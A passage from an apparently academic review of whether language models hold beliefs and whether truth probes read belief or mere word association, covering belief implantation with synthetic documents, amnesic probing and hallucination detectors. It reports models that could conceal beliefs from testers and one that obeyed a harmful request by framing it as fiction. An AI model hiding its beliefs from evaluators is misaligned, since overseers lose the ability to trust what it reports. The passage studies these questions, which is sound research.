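| Mixtral-8x22B-instruct | 87.7% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 78% |
| Claude-2.0 | 71.0% | 72.6% | 82.7% | 59% |

The verdicts match more often than they would if the errors were unrelated, and for Claude-2.0 the gap is large. When that model is wrong about birds, it tends to be wrong about blackbirds in the same way, as we would expect if it had a false belief about birds. The comparison is rough, because the overall accuracy includes the middle statements, and a model that made most of its errors on those statements would have a smaller gap.

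These measures would not detect an association with Lyon. A model that denies that Lyon is the capital never accepts the first statement of a triple about it, so the coherence score leaves the triple out. For a dispositionalist this is the right result, provided the questions cover enough situations. But Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering gives only limited evidence of belief, and that a model that is consistent on one set of questions may not be consistent on others.

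They also found that a model's truthfulness can depend on the preceding conversation. When the conversation began with ten question–answer pairs, many of them false, GPT-4's average truthfulness changed little but varied more from one sample to the next. After longer runs of false answers, GPT-4 began to imitate them. The older models did not, possibly because they were less able to learn from context.

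### Believing and playing a part

If a model's answers depend on the character it is playing, they may reveal only what that character believes. A model playing a medieval astronomer can say that the sun goes round the earth, draw the conclusions that follow from this and stay consistent for the whole conversation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model itself believes, but Ward and colleagues accept it because their framework describes models as acting out characters and measures those characters' traits.

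A 2025 experiment showed that standard measures handle the difference badly. A researcher trained Llama-3.3-70B on 10,000 synthetic documents that said honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when in fact the sugar helps preserve it. Four tests then measured whether the model believed this. Two were multiple-choice, one with the correct version among the options and one without. The third used open questions, and in the fourth the model had to reason about both versions and choose one.

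For comparison, the researcher gave the same four tests to the original model and told it to pretend that the false claim was true. It scored 100% on all four. The original model also outscored the trained one on every test when given just ten examples of answers that went along with absurd claims, such as that the Pacific is smaller than Lake Superior. A model told to pretend presumably does not believe the claim, so a high score cannot show that a model believes it.

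One reply is that the tests work well if nobody tells the model to pretend. The researcher accepts this for unmodified models. But people who develop methods for implanting beliefs will keep whatever raises the test score, so they may end up with a method that works as a hidden instruction to pretend.

The proposed improvement is to choose a false belief that would make the model do harm if it acted on it. Models learn in training to avoid harm, so one that is only pretending should drop the pretence when a user is in danger. The researcher's example was the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink. The test questions came from imaginary users who were about to drink it undiluted.

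The results did not validate the test. No version of the model endorsed drinking bleach often, and the version told to pretend did so most, at about 20%. The trained model had also scored poorly on the open-question test for the bleach claim, so it may never have learned the claim properly. The test's main assumption is also doubtful, because the researcher saw another model, DeepSeek's R1, comply with a harmful request while its reasoning described the situation as fictional. A reader suggested using a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only when combined with another fact. For example, a model taught that uranium is lighter than air could be asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

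Dispositionalists can answer part of the objection by pointing out that the instructed model's false answers should disappear when the instruction is removed. The answers therefore fail Schwitzgebel's condition of stability, which the four tests did not measure. This reply is weaker when the pretence comes from training, because if a model kept it up in every situation, whatever the stakes, a dispositionalist would have little reason to call it a pretence.

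### Beliefs that a model conceals

The opposite difficulty is that a model can have a belief that its answers conceal. The dispositional account allows for this, as it does for Joe's lie about the beer. But a tester observes the model only in test situations, and a model that recognises them could conceal the belief in all of them.

Probes are attractive because they might detect beliefs that a model conceals. Dennett describes two opposing views of belief, one of which holds that facts about the brain could in principle settle what people believe even if they are determined to be "silent or disingenuous". A dispositionalist can use a probe without accepting that view. Schwitzgebel accepts that an internal representation might accompany every belief, and objects only to defining belief by it. A probe's reading could then be evidence of a hidden disposition, provided such readings have predicted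 what models do when they aren't concealing anything. A reading from an inert association would be a false positive, because the model lacks the disposition that the reading seems to indicate.

### Four cases in which the views differ

The table applies the three views to a supposed belief that Lyon is the capital of France. In the latent case, the model answers "Lyon" only to a few leading prompts. In the third case, it says "Paris" but plans trips to the capital as if it were Lyon. In the fourth, it says "Lyon" but plans as if the capital were Paris.

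| Case | A decodable truth signal is enough | The model must use the representation | Belief is a pattern of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert everywhere | Yes, if a truth probe reads "Lyon" as true | No | No |
| Latent | Yes, on the same condition | Usually no, because the model does not tend to use it | Mostly no; in between if the triggers are common and varied |
| Used but denied | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes if the model is lying; in between if nothing excuses the denial |
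| Said but not used | Depends on the probe's reading | No, if the answer does not come from a representation of Lyon as the true capital | In between, or no if the model is playing a part |

The second and third views agree about the inert case, though for different reasons. Only the second requires an internal representation that causes the behaviour. Schwitzgebel remarks that on a purely behavioural view even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it could always act exactly as a believer does. The difference matters when a model stores a fact in a form that researchers can't decode, as GPT-J apparently does with the names of chief executives. Its consistent answers are then evidence of belief on the third view, but on the second, researchers can't confirm the belief until they find the representation.

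Some researchers who define belief by its role would still include associations that leave the answer unchanged. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) call their approach functionalist, but they count any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the prompt as a belief, even if it may not systematically affect the final decision. On this definition, if a prompt says that the capital of France is New York, the model can have competing beliefs in Paris and New York.

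One way to measure a belief's dominance is to copy activations from each layer and step of the model's reasoning into a neutral prompt and record how often the resulting text names the concept. The true answer's lead is its score minus the false answer's score. When a sentence of the form "New York is a city" came before the question, the median lead fell from 0.45 to 0.34 in Gemma-3 27B and from 0.61 to 0.49 in Llama-3 70B. Such a sentence gives no reason to think that New York is the capital of France, so the measure responds partly to whether a concept has simply been mentioned. The representations can still affect the final answer, since amplifying one of them steered the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of attempts.

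Some people sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, places them in between believing and not believing, because sincere judgement does not automatically change a person's other dispositions. A model can also say one thing and act on another, but the case is clearer when it says "Lyon" because it was told to pretend. The instruction explains the answer, so the model's plans based on Paris are better evidence of what it believes.

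## Do truth probes read the features that drive the answer?

If belief requires use, a truth probe measures belief only to the extent that it reads information the model uses. An accurate probe may instead have learned the task from its own training labels, or it may read information that is in the activation but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers studying grammar in language models developed a check for each problem in 2019 and 2020.

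### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control tasks described earlier, in which a probe has to memorise random labels. An activation may preserve everything about its input, so a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any labelling of the words, whether or not the model represents it.

The main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task replaced these with one random tag for each word in the vocabulary. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

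On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising random ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of these controls. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task quite unlike language.

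Truth probes that work on new topics have passed a harder test, because they can't have memorised labels for topics missing from their training data. But even a perfectly selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing information about it and measuring how much worse the model performs. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then remove the directions it relied on by projection. They repeat this on what remains until no new classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues its computation from the altered activations.

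The method has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, because any removal may do some damage. The other adds the correct labels back to the activations and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows results for BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. All figures are percentages.

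| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries accurately from BERT's representations, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property affected the model's predictions.

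The input in these runs included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The same information was unused on one set of inputs and had a small effect on another. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information in later activations is left over from that use. An association with Lyon could be left over in the same way.

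Removal can also do too much damage. BERT's activations have 768 components, and erasing the grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated that experiment. The original method cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used these relations.

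They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the mean of all other labels to that label's mean. LEACE provably removes all linearly decodable information about a property. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random removal. LEACE left accuracy at 86.8%. BERT does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop suggested. A crude removal method could likewise make an inert false association look essential.

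### Splitting a truth probe into features

In the two-component example, the probe misread a statement because the probe's direction combined a component the model used with one it did not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for such a combination in a real truth probe.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

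h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on are called features, and each number f measures how active a feature is. Training rewards the network for reconstructing h with most of these numbers at zero, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property. Here the dictionary had 16,384 features. The probe's score can be split in the same way:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

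Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged factual statements True or False under an instruction to answer wrongly. The probe was the general truth direction of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, applied at layer 20 to the last token before the answer. It scored a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The other used how much the model's margin, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", changed when a feature became slightly more active. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, and the top 200 had 22. These overlaps were small, but larger than the 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance.

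The researchers then removed features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The probe's score changed more when the probe-only features were removed (by a relative 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). Part of a truth probe's score can therefore change a good deal with little effect on the answers, as it would have to for an inert association to mislead the probe. However, the features were not false attributes, so the result applies to the Lyon case only by analogy.

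Removing the probe-only features also changed several times as many answers as removing random ones, so they were not inert. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank in repeat experiments. Across five random samples of the data, removing shared features changed 10.5% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 5.9%. When features were ranked on half of the statements and removed on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one kind of instruction.

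The model also answered "True" most of the time, on 710 of 800 statements in one run before the shared features were removed. Removing the features changed 86 of those 710 answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of the other 90 to "True" (4%). The features seem to support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct, and removing them did not make the model more honest.

A feature that aligns closely with the probe adds nothing to the score if it is inactive on the test statements. The researchers therefore also selected 16 features by their actual contribution, f(w·d), which combines activity and alignment. This comparison complicates the main finding. The table gives averages over five samples.

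| Removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features with the largest contribution to the score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest effect on the margin | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the answers. The mismatch is therefore mainly between the answers and the probe's *weights*, and the features the probe read on these statements were much closer to those the model used. In a separate comparison, removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction matters, but most answers did not depend on it at that layer and token.

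This kind of analysis does not work for every probe. For a probe that detects cheating in computer code, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. The features that a logistic regression truth probe reads also depend on how strongly training penalizes large weights. The top 30 features under the strongest penalty had almost nothing in common with the top 30 under no penalty, though both probes were at least 98% accurate on their training data.

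### Decodable information with little effect

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report an even smaller effect for a related signal. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a problem correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time. When they removed the directions that carried this signal, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed.

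The 1.5% is weak evidence that models ignore the signal. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little decodable information to remove. The test also used only the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. If every model attempted all five, 1.5% is about one changed answer out of 70. The figure rose to 5.5% on 224 problems that at least ten of the models had solved. The signal also concerns the model's own success rather than the truth of a statement, and a model could solve a problem without using any estimate of whether it will succeed.

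*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) found that decoding a category worked much better than editing it. The study used linear maps to read which larger category an item belongs to, such as Cetacea for "dolphin". It then subtracted the direction for the right category, added the direction for a wrong one and checked whether the model then preferred the wrong category. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps read the right category 80% of the time, but the edit succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

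The researchers kept only items that the models classified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen3 14B had the knowledge and could use it. The model may have relied on another copy of that knowledge, or on a form that the linear directions did not capture. A failed edit along one direction is therefore weak evidence that an association is inert.

Information can also strongly affect the answer even when it is hard to decode. In the object-counting model from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probes recovered little about the total count from object tokens in the middle layers. Yet copying one of these tokens from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. A false attribute could therefore affect the answer even if a probe finds no trace of it.

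### How an inert direction can look used

Makelov and colleagues explain how an intervention can create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Let n be a causally disconnected direction that differs between inputs A and B, and let r be a dormant direction that is the same for both. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. Patching from A into B along (n + r)/√2 gives the activation

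h_B + ½(n·h_A − n·h_B)(n + r)

The change along n has no effect on the output. But the patch also makes the component along r depend on the difference in n, and r can affect the output. Patching along n or r alone would not have changed the output.

Removing a component can cause the same problem. In their three-unit network, where the output is twice the second unit plus the third, an input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Removing the component along the diagonal between the first two units leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. The diagonal looks essential, although the network normally passes its signal through the third unit. If a researcher's estimate of the "Lyon" direction partly overlapped with a dormant direction, removing the estimated direction could change the answer even though the association was inert.

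Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct completion is "Mary". The model tells the names apart partly by their order, and earlier work had found that one MLP layer contributed little to this. They trained one direction in that layer's internal values and another in the residual stream, each to make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the two names was closed by patching along each direction. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

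| What the patch copies | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a disconnected part of the direction, meaning a part that cannot normally influence the output. Copying the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. The researchers found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, a part counts as disconnected if three attention heads that perform most of this task do not read it. The researchers recommend intervening on the residual stream, because every earlier component writes to it and no earlier signal at that token can bypass it.

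Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. They point out that the test for disconnected parts also flags the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Without the disconnected part, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

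Their objection is stronger than this number suggests. The same calculation for the supposedly misleading diagonal gives 2.6, so the test favours the wrong direction. If the remaining part is instead rescaled to length 1, both directions produce the full output of 5, and the test cannot tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the three units swaps the roles of the directions. Their argument depends on real models, where MLP layers and attention heads are more natural units.

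Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The trained MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, and that three effects of this size together would change it. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction trained on one pair will fit that pair and little else. This objection does not apply to the experiment on names, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

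Tanyel and Ayvaz later gave a more general explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching the orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the names experiment, patching the direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole layer had an effect of −8%, which implies an effect of about −55% for the rest of the layer. Makelov and colleagues think the names result is more likely a by-product of the intervention than a sign that the layer really contains two large effects that cancel.

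A test for inert associations can reduce this risk without settling the dispute. The tester should find the "Lyon" direction with a method that ignores the effect of the intervention, such as a difference of means, so that the direction isn't chosen for having a large effect. The tester should also compare the effect of patching that direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place.

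### How a used direction can look inert

The opposite error can occur when a model holds two copies of an association, because the second keeps the answer the same after a researcher removes the first. The second copy may be inactive at first. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some components do little until another component fails, then perform its function. Such a backup could also hide the association's effect on the model's confidence on ordinary prompts, where the model answers "Paris" anyway.

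The remedy is to remove the association from every layer and token where a probe finds it, then train new probes to check that none can recover it. But each further removal risks more unrelated damage, as with the 738 directions removed from BERT. A careful tester would remove a few directions at a time and compare each step with removing the same number of random directions. Linear methods would still miss a copy of the association stored nonlinearly.

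### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have checked whether a false attribute that passes a test for inertness raises a truth probe's score for the matching false sentence. Existing methods are sufficient to run this experiment.

The tester would start with countries for which an attribute probe finds a false capital that the model never gives, such as Lyon for France. For each country, the tester would choose as a control a second false city that is about as common in text but that the attribute probe ranks low, perhaps Toulouse for France. The tester should train the truth probe on affirmative and negated statements about other countries, so that it cannot learn anything about France from its labels.

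The next step is to test whether the association is inert. The tester removes it at the token "France" in every layer and compares the model's outputs before and after. The prompts should include direct questions, tasks that depend on the answer (such as travel advice), and prompts built to trigger "Lyon". The tester must also ask the model whether "The capital of France is Lyon" is true. If removing the association changes that judgement, the model uses the association to judge truth, which is the role a truth probe is meant to measure.

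For associations that pass, the tester reads the truth probe's score at the full stop. Let s be the score with the association in place and s₀ the score after its removal. The effect on the probe is

[s(Lyon) − s₀(Lyon)] − [s(Toulouse) − s₀(Toulouse)]

The second bracket corrects for any general disturbance from changing the activations at "France". In an example with invented scores, the removal lowers the Lyon sentence's score from −1.0 to −2.5 and changes the Toulouse sentence's from −2.6 to −2.5. The effect is then 1.5 − (−0.1) = 1.6. The association raised the Lyon sentence's score, but a probe with a threshold of 0 still labels the sentence false.

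| Truth probe's score for the Lyon sentence | Model's outputs after removal | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The association raises it above the threshold | Unchanged | The probe labels as true a sentence that the model rejects, and a lie detector would report a lie when the model denies it |
| The association raises it, but not above the threshold | Unchanged | The probe picks up the association without misclassifying the sentence |
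| No effect beyond the control | Unchanged | The association does not affect this probe at this layer, though it might affect another |
| The association raises it | Changed on some prompts | The association is not inert over these prompts, so the higher score may reflect something the model uses |

The first outcome would count as a hidden false belief if a decodable truth signal is enough for belief, but as a probe error if belief requires the model to use that signal or to show a pattern of behaviour.

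If none of the associations that pass the inertness test affects the truth probe, they may all be too weak to do so. The test tends to select weak associations, because strong ones are more likely to change an answer somewhere and fail. The tester should therefore measure the strength of every association, including those that narrowly fail, and check whether the truth probe's score rises with strength.

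## Do truth probes separate truth from strong association?

If a truth probe had learned to measure how strongly the words in a statement are associated, its score would rise with the strength of the association. Ordinary training data might not reveal this. "Paris" is strongly associated with "France" and "Nairobi" is not, so such a probe would correctly label "The capital of France is Paris" as true and "The capital of France is Nairobi" as false. It would probably mislabel "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true, and it might do the same with "The capital of France is Lyon".

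### What happens when a statement is negated

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but hardly changes how strongly its other words are associated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used this to test Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. They rebuilt the probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and ran them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

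The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers. The training data for the third column contained no negated sentences. The training data for the last column included the affirmative statements on the tested topic and negated statements on the other topic.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
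| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that tracked truth should have scored about 82%. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation", one of the properties Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" and measured only association would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18%. The actual scores of 37–41% are below guessing, which suggests that association explains part of the result. The scores for companies are too close to 50% to favour any of these explanations.

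Probes trained on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements do better, but a probe could handle negation while still measuring association, by reversing its score whenever the sentence contains "not". Such a probe would still label "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true. Only false statements with strong associations can reveal this problem. Azaria and Mitchell's data include falsehoods such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom", which few people would be tempted to believe.

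The same data also include the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If enough labels follow common opinion, a probe that tracks common belief will score better than one that tracks truth.

### Other features satisfy the same training objective

Contrast-consistent search trains without labels, so it avoids that problem. Burns and colleagues justify the method by arguing that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the method's loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

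Let h be such a property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives the "Yes" version the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest possible. Suppose h is 1 whenever a question pairs two strongly associated names. The probe then answers "yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and also to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", and its loss is still zero.

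The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including several on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the unsupervised probes classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

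In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did well on other topics.

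These failures depend on the training method and the model. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than tracking her opinion. That would be closer to association than to anyone's belief.

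None of the experiments varied the strength of a factual association. But Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups of people, because doing so helps predict what those people write. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a probe could score that statement as true either because of the association or because it detects a popular opinion.

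### Hallucinations that rest on an association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of errors in models' own answers. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. It may also answer with almost nothing to go on, for example by saying "Portland" when asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born.

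To separate the two kinds, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. They ran each prompt normally and then again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later tokens could not draw on it. If P and Q are the two resulting distributions over the next token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much they differ:

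JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (16%) were associated.

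The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and the unassociated group may include errors that depend on the name as much as those answers do. The test also doesn't show why an answer depends on the name, so a model that guessed a father's surname from his daughter's would probably count as relying on an association.

Inside Llama-3-8B, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall. The activations at the person's name were about as large as for correct answers, and attention carried a strong signal from the name to the end of the prompt, though the sorting method makes the attention result likely. For unassociated hallucinations, the activations at the name were up to about 5% smaller in the middle layers, and attention carried less information forward. By layer 25, the final activations of unassociated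 hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while those of associated hallucinations overlapped with correct answers.

Associated hallucinations were mostly about well-known people. They made up 14% of answers about the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 1% of answers about those with the least-viewed pages.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

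| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral-7B, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. The probes on activations did better than guessing on associated hallucinations, so the activations contain some information about which answers are correct, but far too little for a reliable detector.

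Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate on questions that led to them to only 33%.

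The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. This is a problem for using probes to check facts, but less clearly one for using them to measure belief. A model that confidently says Obama was born in Chicago may believe it, in which case a belief probe should score the statement as true. The experiment compares the probes' outputs with the facts, not with the model's beliefs, so it can't show whether a probe has detected a false belief or only an association.

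### Planted correlations between surnames and attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of the association directly. They generated profiles of 20,000 imaginary people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on half of them. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute. A person received that value with probability ρ and a random one otherwise. If there are K possible values, the chance that a person has the one assigned to their surname is

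ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible cities and ρ = 0.9, this is 90.1%. At ρ = 0, the surname carries no information. The profiles define what is true in this imaginary world, so the training data contain no false statements at any value of ρ.

As ρ increased, all the detection methods became less accurate, including linear probes and several measures of the model's uncertainty. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the profiles to the training of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

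They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models refused, and the less accurately they recalled facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters were no more robust than models with 100 million. The unfamiliar people had the same distribution of names as the familiar ones, so the models could not use unusual names as a cue to refuse.

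A theoretical model explains why confidence is a poor guide in this situation. Inputs are points on a sphere, and each has the label +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere the label is +1 with probability 0.99, in another it is −1 with the same probability, and in the rest either label is equally likely. The expected label in the first part is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

and it is −0.98 in the second and 0 in the rest. A detector flags an output as a hallucination if the size of the model's prediction is below a fixed threshold. For a broad class of models that fit every training example and still generalize, Wang and colleagues prove that predictions for new points in the correlated parts approach at least 0.98 in size as the training set grows. No threshold below 0.98 will catch them. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check, since its confidence would be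 low everywhere else, but it would have learned nothing general.

The theorem covers detectors based on confidence, so it doesn't explain why the linear probes fail, since they could in principle use other information. The theorem is also more about distinguishing remembering from guessing than truth from falsehood. In the correlated parts, a guess is right 99% of the time. If the unfamiliar people follow the planted rule, a model that answers from the surname at ρ = 0.9 is also usually right, although the refusal test counts its answer as a failure.

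Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four larger models from 2024 and 2025, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. They estimated how strongly the things named in a question are associated with those named in the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. If 100 articles mention France, 20 mention Lyon and 15 mention both, the result is 15/(100 + 20 − 15) = 0.14. All four models, including GPT-5, were more confident and answered more consistently when this value was higher. In the two models whose activations the researchers could read, linear probes and the other detectors became less accurate as the values rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the fifth with the highest values. The researchers did not control these values as they had controlled ρ, so something else about the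 questions could explain part of the trend.

### A third class for unfamiliar statements

A probe that can only output "true" or "false" must choose one even for statements about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-class probes often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence.

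The paper's alternative combines three linear probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". During training, the method searches each sentence for the tokens that best indicate its class, and it looks only at the part where the claim becomes complete, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then converts the three rescaled scores z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(true)) + exp(z(false)) + exp(z(neither))]

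This probe classified statements more accurately and transferred better to other topics. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were almost fully separate, rather than opposites. The pair scored 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions it covers, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two fully separate directions.

The new direction for "true" also had a larger causal effect. The researchers shifted the activation just before the claim was complete and measured how much more this changed the log-probability of the correct word than of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the new direction and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction. The two-dimensional method of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reached 0.41, although it classified statements less well.

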